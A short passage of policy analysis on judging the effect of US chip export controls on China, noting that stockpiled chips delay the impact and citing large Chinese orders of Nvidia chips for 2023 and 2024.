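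Comparing tasks that need very different amounts of computing power would give more useful evidence. If the controls matter, the Chinese lag should be longest in the work that needs the most chips, such as the largest training runs and serving millions of customers at once. The gap just after a new rule is weak evidence of whether the rule will work, because stockpiled chips can postpone its effect for a year or more. Chinese companies ordered more than $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024, after Washington had banned the best ones but while they could still buy slower versions.
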